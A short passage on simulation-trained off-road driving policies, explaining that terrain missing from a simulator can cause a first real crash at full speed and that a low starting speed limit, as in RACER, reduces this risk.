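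On rough ground, it is harder to estimate how many real crashes simulation prevents. A simulated car can learn to avoid trees and steep side slopes without damaging a real one, but if the simulator leaves out soft soil or hidden roots, the real car will first meet them at whatever speed the policy learned to drive. A policy straight from simulation may then crash less often than one that learns on the car, but its first crash could be at full speed. Starting the real car with a low speed limit, as RACER does, would reduce this risk.
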